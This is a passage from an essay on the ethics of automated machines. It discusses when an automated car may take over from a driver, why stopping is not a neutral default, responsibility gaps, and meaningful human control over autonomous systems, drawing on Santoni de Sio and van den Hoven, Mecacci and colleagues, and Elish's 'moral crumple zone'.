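| The same, but slower | 9 | 9 | 60 mph | 0.5 | 0 |
| Well back and in the middle of the lane | 2 | 2 | 40 mph | 0 | 1 |
| In the middle of the lane, heading straight for a stopped lorry | 10 | 2 | 80 mph | 0 | 0 |

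In the last case, neither rule applies, because the car's perfect position in its lane cancels the argument for intervening. The program then gives a middling score, which Narayanan treats as a grey area. A designer could add a rule about lorries. Narayanan tested the program only in simulation, with settings he chose for demonstration. Out of 308 simulated moments, the program found no ethical case for taking over in 227, a clear case in 61 and a grey area in 20. These figures describe the simulation's inputs and don't measure how often real drivers need such help.

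The program's treatment of autonomy is a deeper problem. One part of the program assesses whether taking over is a duty, and another assesses whether it is good, considering the effect on the driver's autonomy. But both parts use the same three sensors, none of which detects what the driver knows or intends. Hooker's test would start with what she knows and intends. If she has not seen the lorry, the car can brake without violating her autonomy, just as the bystander could drag the woman out of the road. If she is drifting out of her lane on purpose to avoid debris, taking the wheel would stop her from carrying out a good plan.

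The test also limits what the car may do next. Braking for the lorry prevents only the crash, while keeping control for the rest of the journey would prevent much more. Narayanan suggests that the same rules can identify when the risks have fallen and the car should hand back control. But low risk readings do not show that the driver is ready to take over. If she fainted before the car intervened, handing back control might kill her, and it would not really respect her autonomy.

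### Stopping is not neutral

Designers often make stopping the default when a machine cannot determine what to do. Stopping usually benefits some people and harms others, even though it can look like abstaining. A care robot that freezes while lifting a patient avoids making a wrong movement but leaves him hanging in the air.

A machine's stops can also affect people who aren't nearby, because others learn to expect them. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, describe how pedestrians might come to rely on automated cars' emergency brakes and cross wherever they like. Some might step out deliberately to hold up traffic. Pedestrians would have more freedom at the expense of passengers' time, and someone who trusted a car to brake could be hurt if it failed to.

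One way to discourage this is to make automated cars drive more aggressively, so that pedestrians remain wary. Mecacci and colleagues discuss this approach as part of a strategy of imitating human drivers, and object that designers could end up deciding which traffic laws a car may break. Either way, a company that sets how readily its cars stop is distributing risk and delay among people who never agreed to it.

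Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so it could matter whether a machine that halts does harm or merely allows it. A machine that runs out of power may merely allow whatever happens next. But a lorry driver who stops on a level crossing does more than allow a train to hit him. Similarly, it is harder to say that a machine merely allows harm by halting when its designers have chosen the stop in advance and know whom it is likely to harm.

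The distinction still has some value. There is some reason to have a machine stop when it interprets its surroundings poorly, because a stationary machine usually does less damage than a moving one and people have time to correct the mistake. These are good reasons for making stopping the default, but they depend on the circumstances, so a designer has to check that they hold for the particular machine and setting, as she would for any other action.

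### Who answers for the outcome?

If stopping and continuing would both harm people, someone may have to answer for the choice. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could know and control its behaviour. When a machine learns from experience, neither its manufacturer nor its operator may be able to predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either of them. Blaming the machine is no more appropriate. Tollon adds that people may feel a strong urge to punish somebody for the harm even when no one is an appropriate target, which he calls a retribution gap.

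Hooker considers the question a "nonproblem". He thinks the behaviour of people and machines alike has causes outside their control, and that holding people responsible is a way of encouraging good behaviour. The law can therefore make manufacturers pay for defects even if they took every precaution, as American product liability law already does. This solves the problem of compensation, but it does not settle whether anybody did wrong, which a victim's family may also want to know.

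Others want to prevent the gap by keeping machines under meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions for such control, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which explained earlier why Sally steers her own car although her instructor could override her.

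The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Good results are not enough, because a system can get them by responding to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that distinguished soldiers from children by a similarly accidental feature would not be under meaningful human control, however well it had done in tests.

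The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who properly understood the system and their own responsibility. This person need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. A pilot who can override a collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that it will let her do what she should. If she could not have discovered a fault, the responsibility may trace back to the engineers.

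A stop button by itself satisfies neither condition. It lets a machine respond to one reason held by one person, and only if she notices the problem, understands it and presses the button in time. If she is looking elsewhere, the button does not make the machine respond to any reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly reject the idea that being present is enough, and give the example of an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that involving a person does not guarantee effective control over systems that work far faster than people can.

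A stop button is not always necessary. Nobody can stop an airbag once a crash has triggered it, but it responds to the facts its designers cared about, and investigators can trace a faulty one to the company that made it. A stop button becomes more important when a machine acts for a long time in conditions its designers could not foresee, because someone may then have a reason to stop it that the designers never considered.

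A stop button can even lead people to assign responsibility less fairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Ito applied to the bored driver of a partly automated car. In Elish's account, the crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by shifting blame to the nearest human operator, who may have had very little real control. A stop button makes the operator easy to blame, since anyone can say afterwards that she should have pressed it.

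Mecacci and colleagues argue that people deserve less blame if they had no fair opportunity to do what others expected of them. On this view, an employee who monitors thirty robotaxis and has two seconds to react to one is mostly a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. The Tempe operator is a harder case because both she and Uber were at fault.

Whether an operator is to blame for failing to stop a machine depends partly on whether she could have seen the problem, had time to act and knew what the stop would do. A company can settle most of this in advance when it decides how many machines she watches, what appears on her screen and how the machine behaves after she presses the button. If she could not have done better, whoever made those decisions is responsible.
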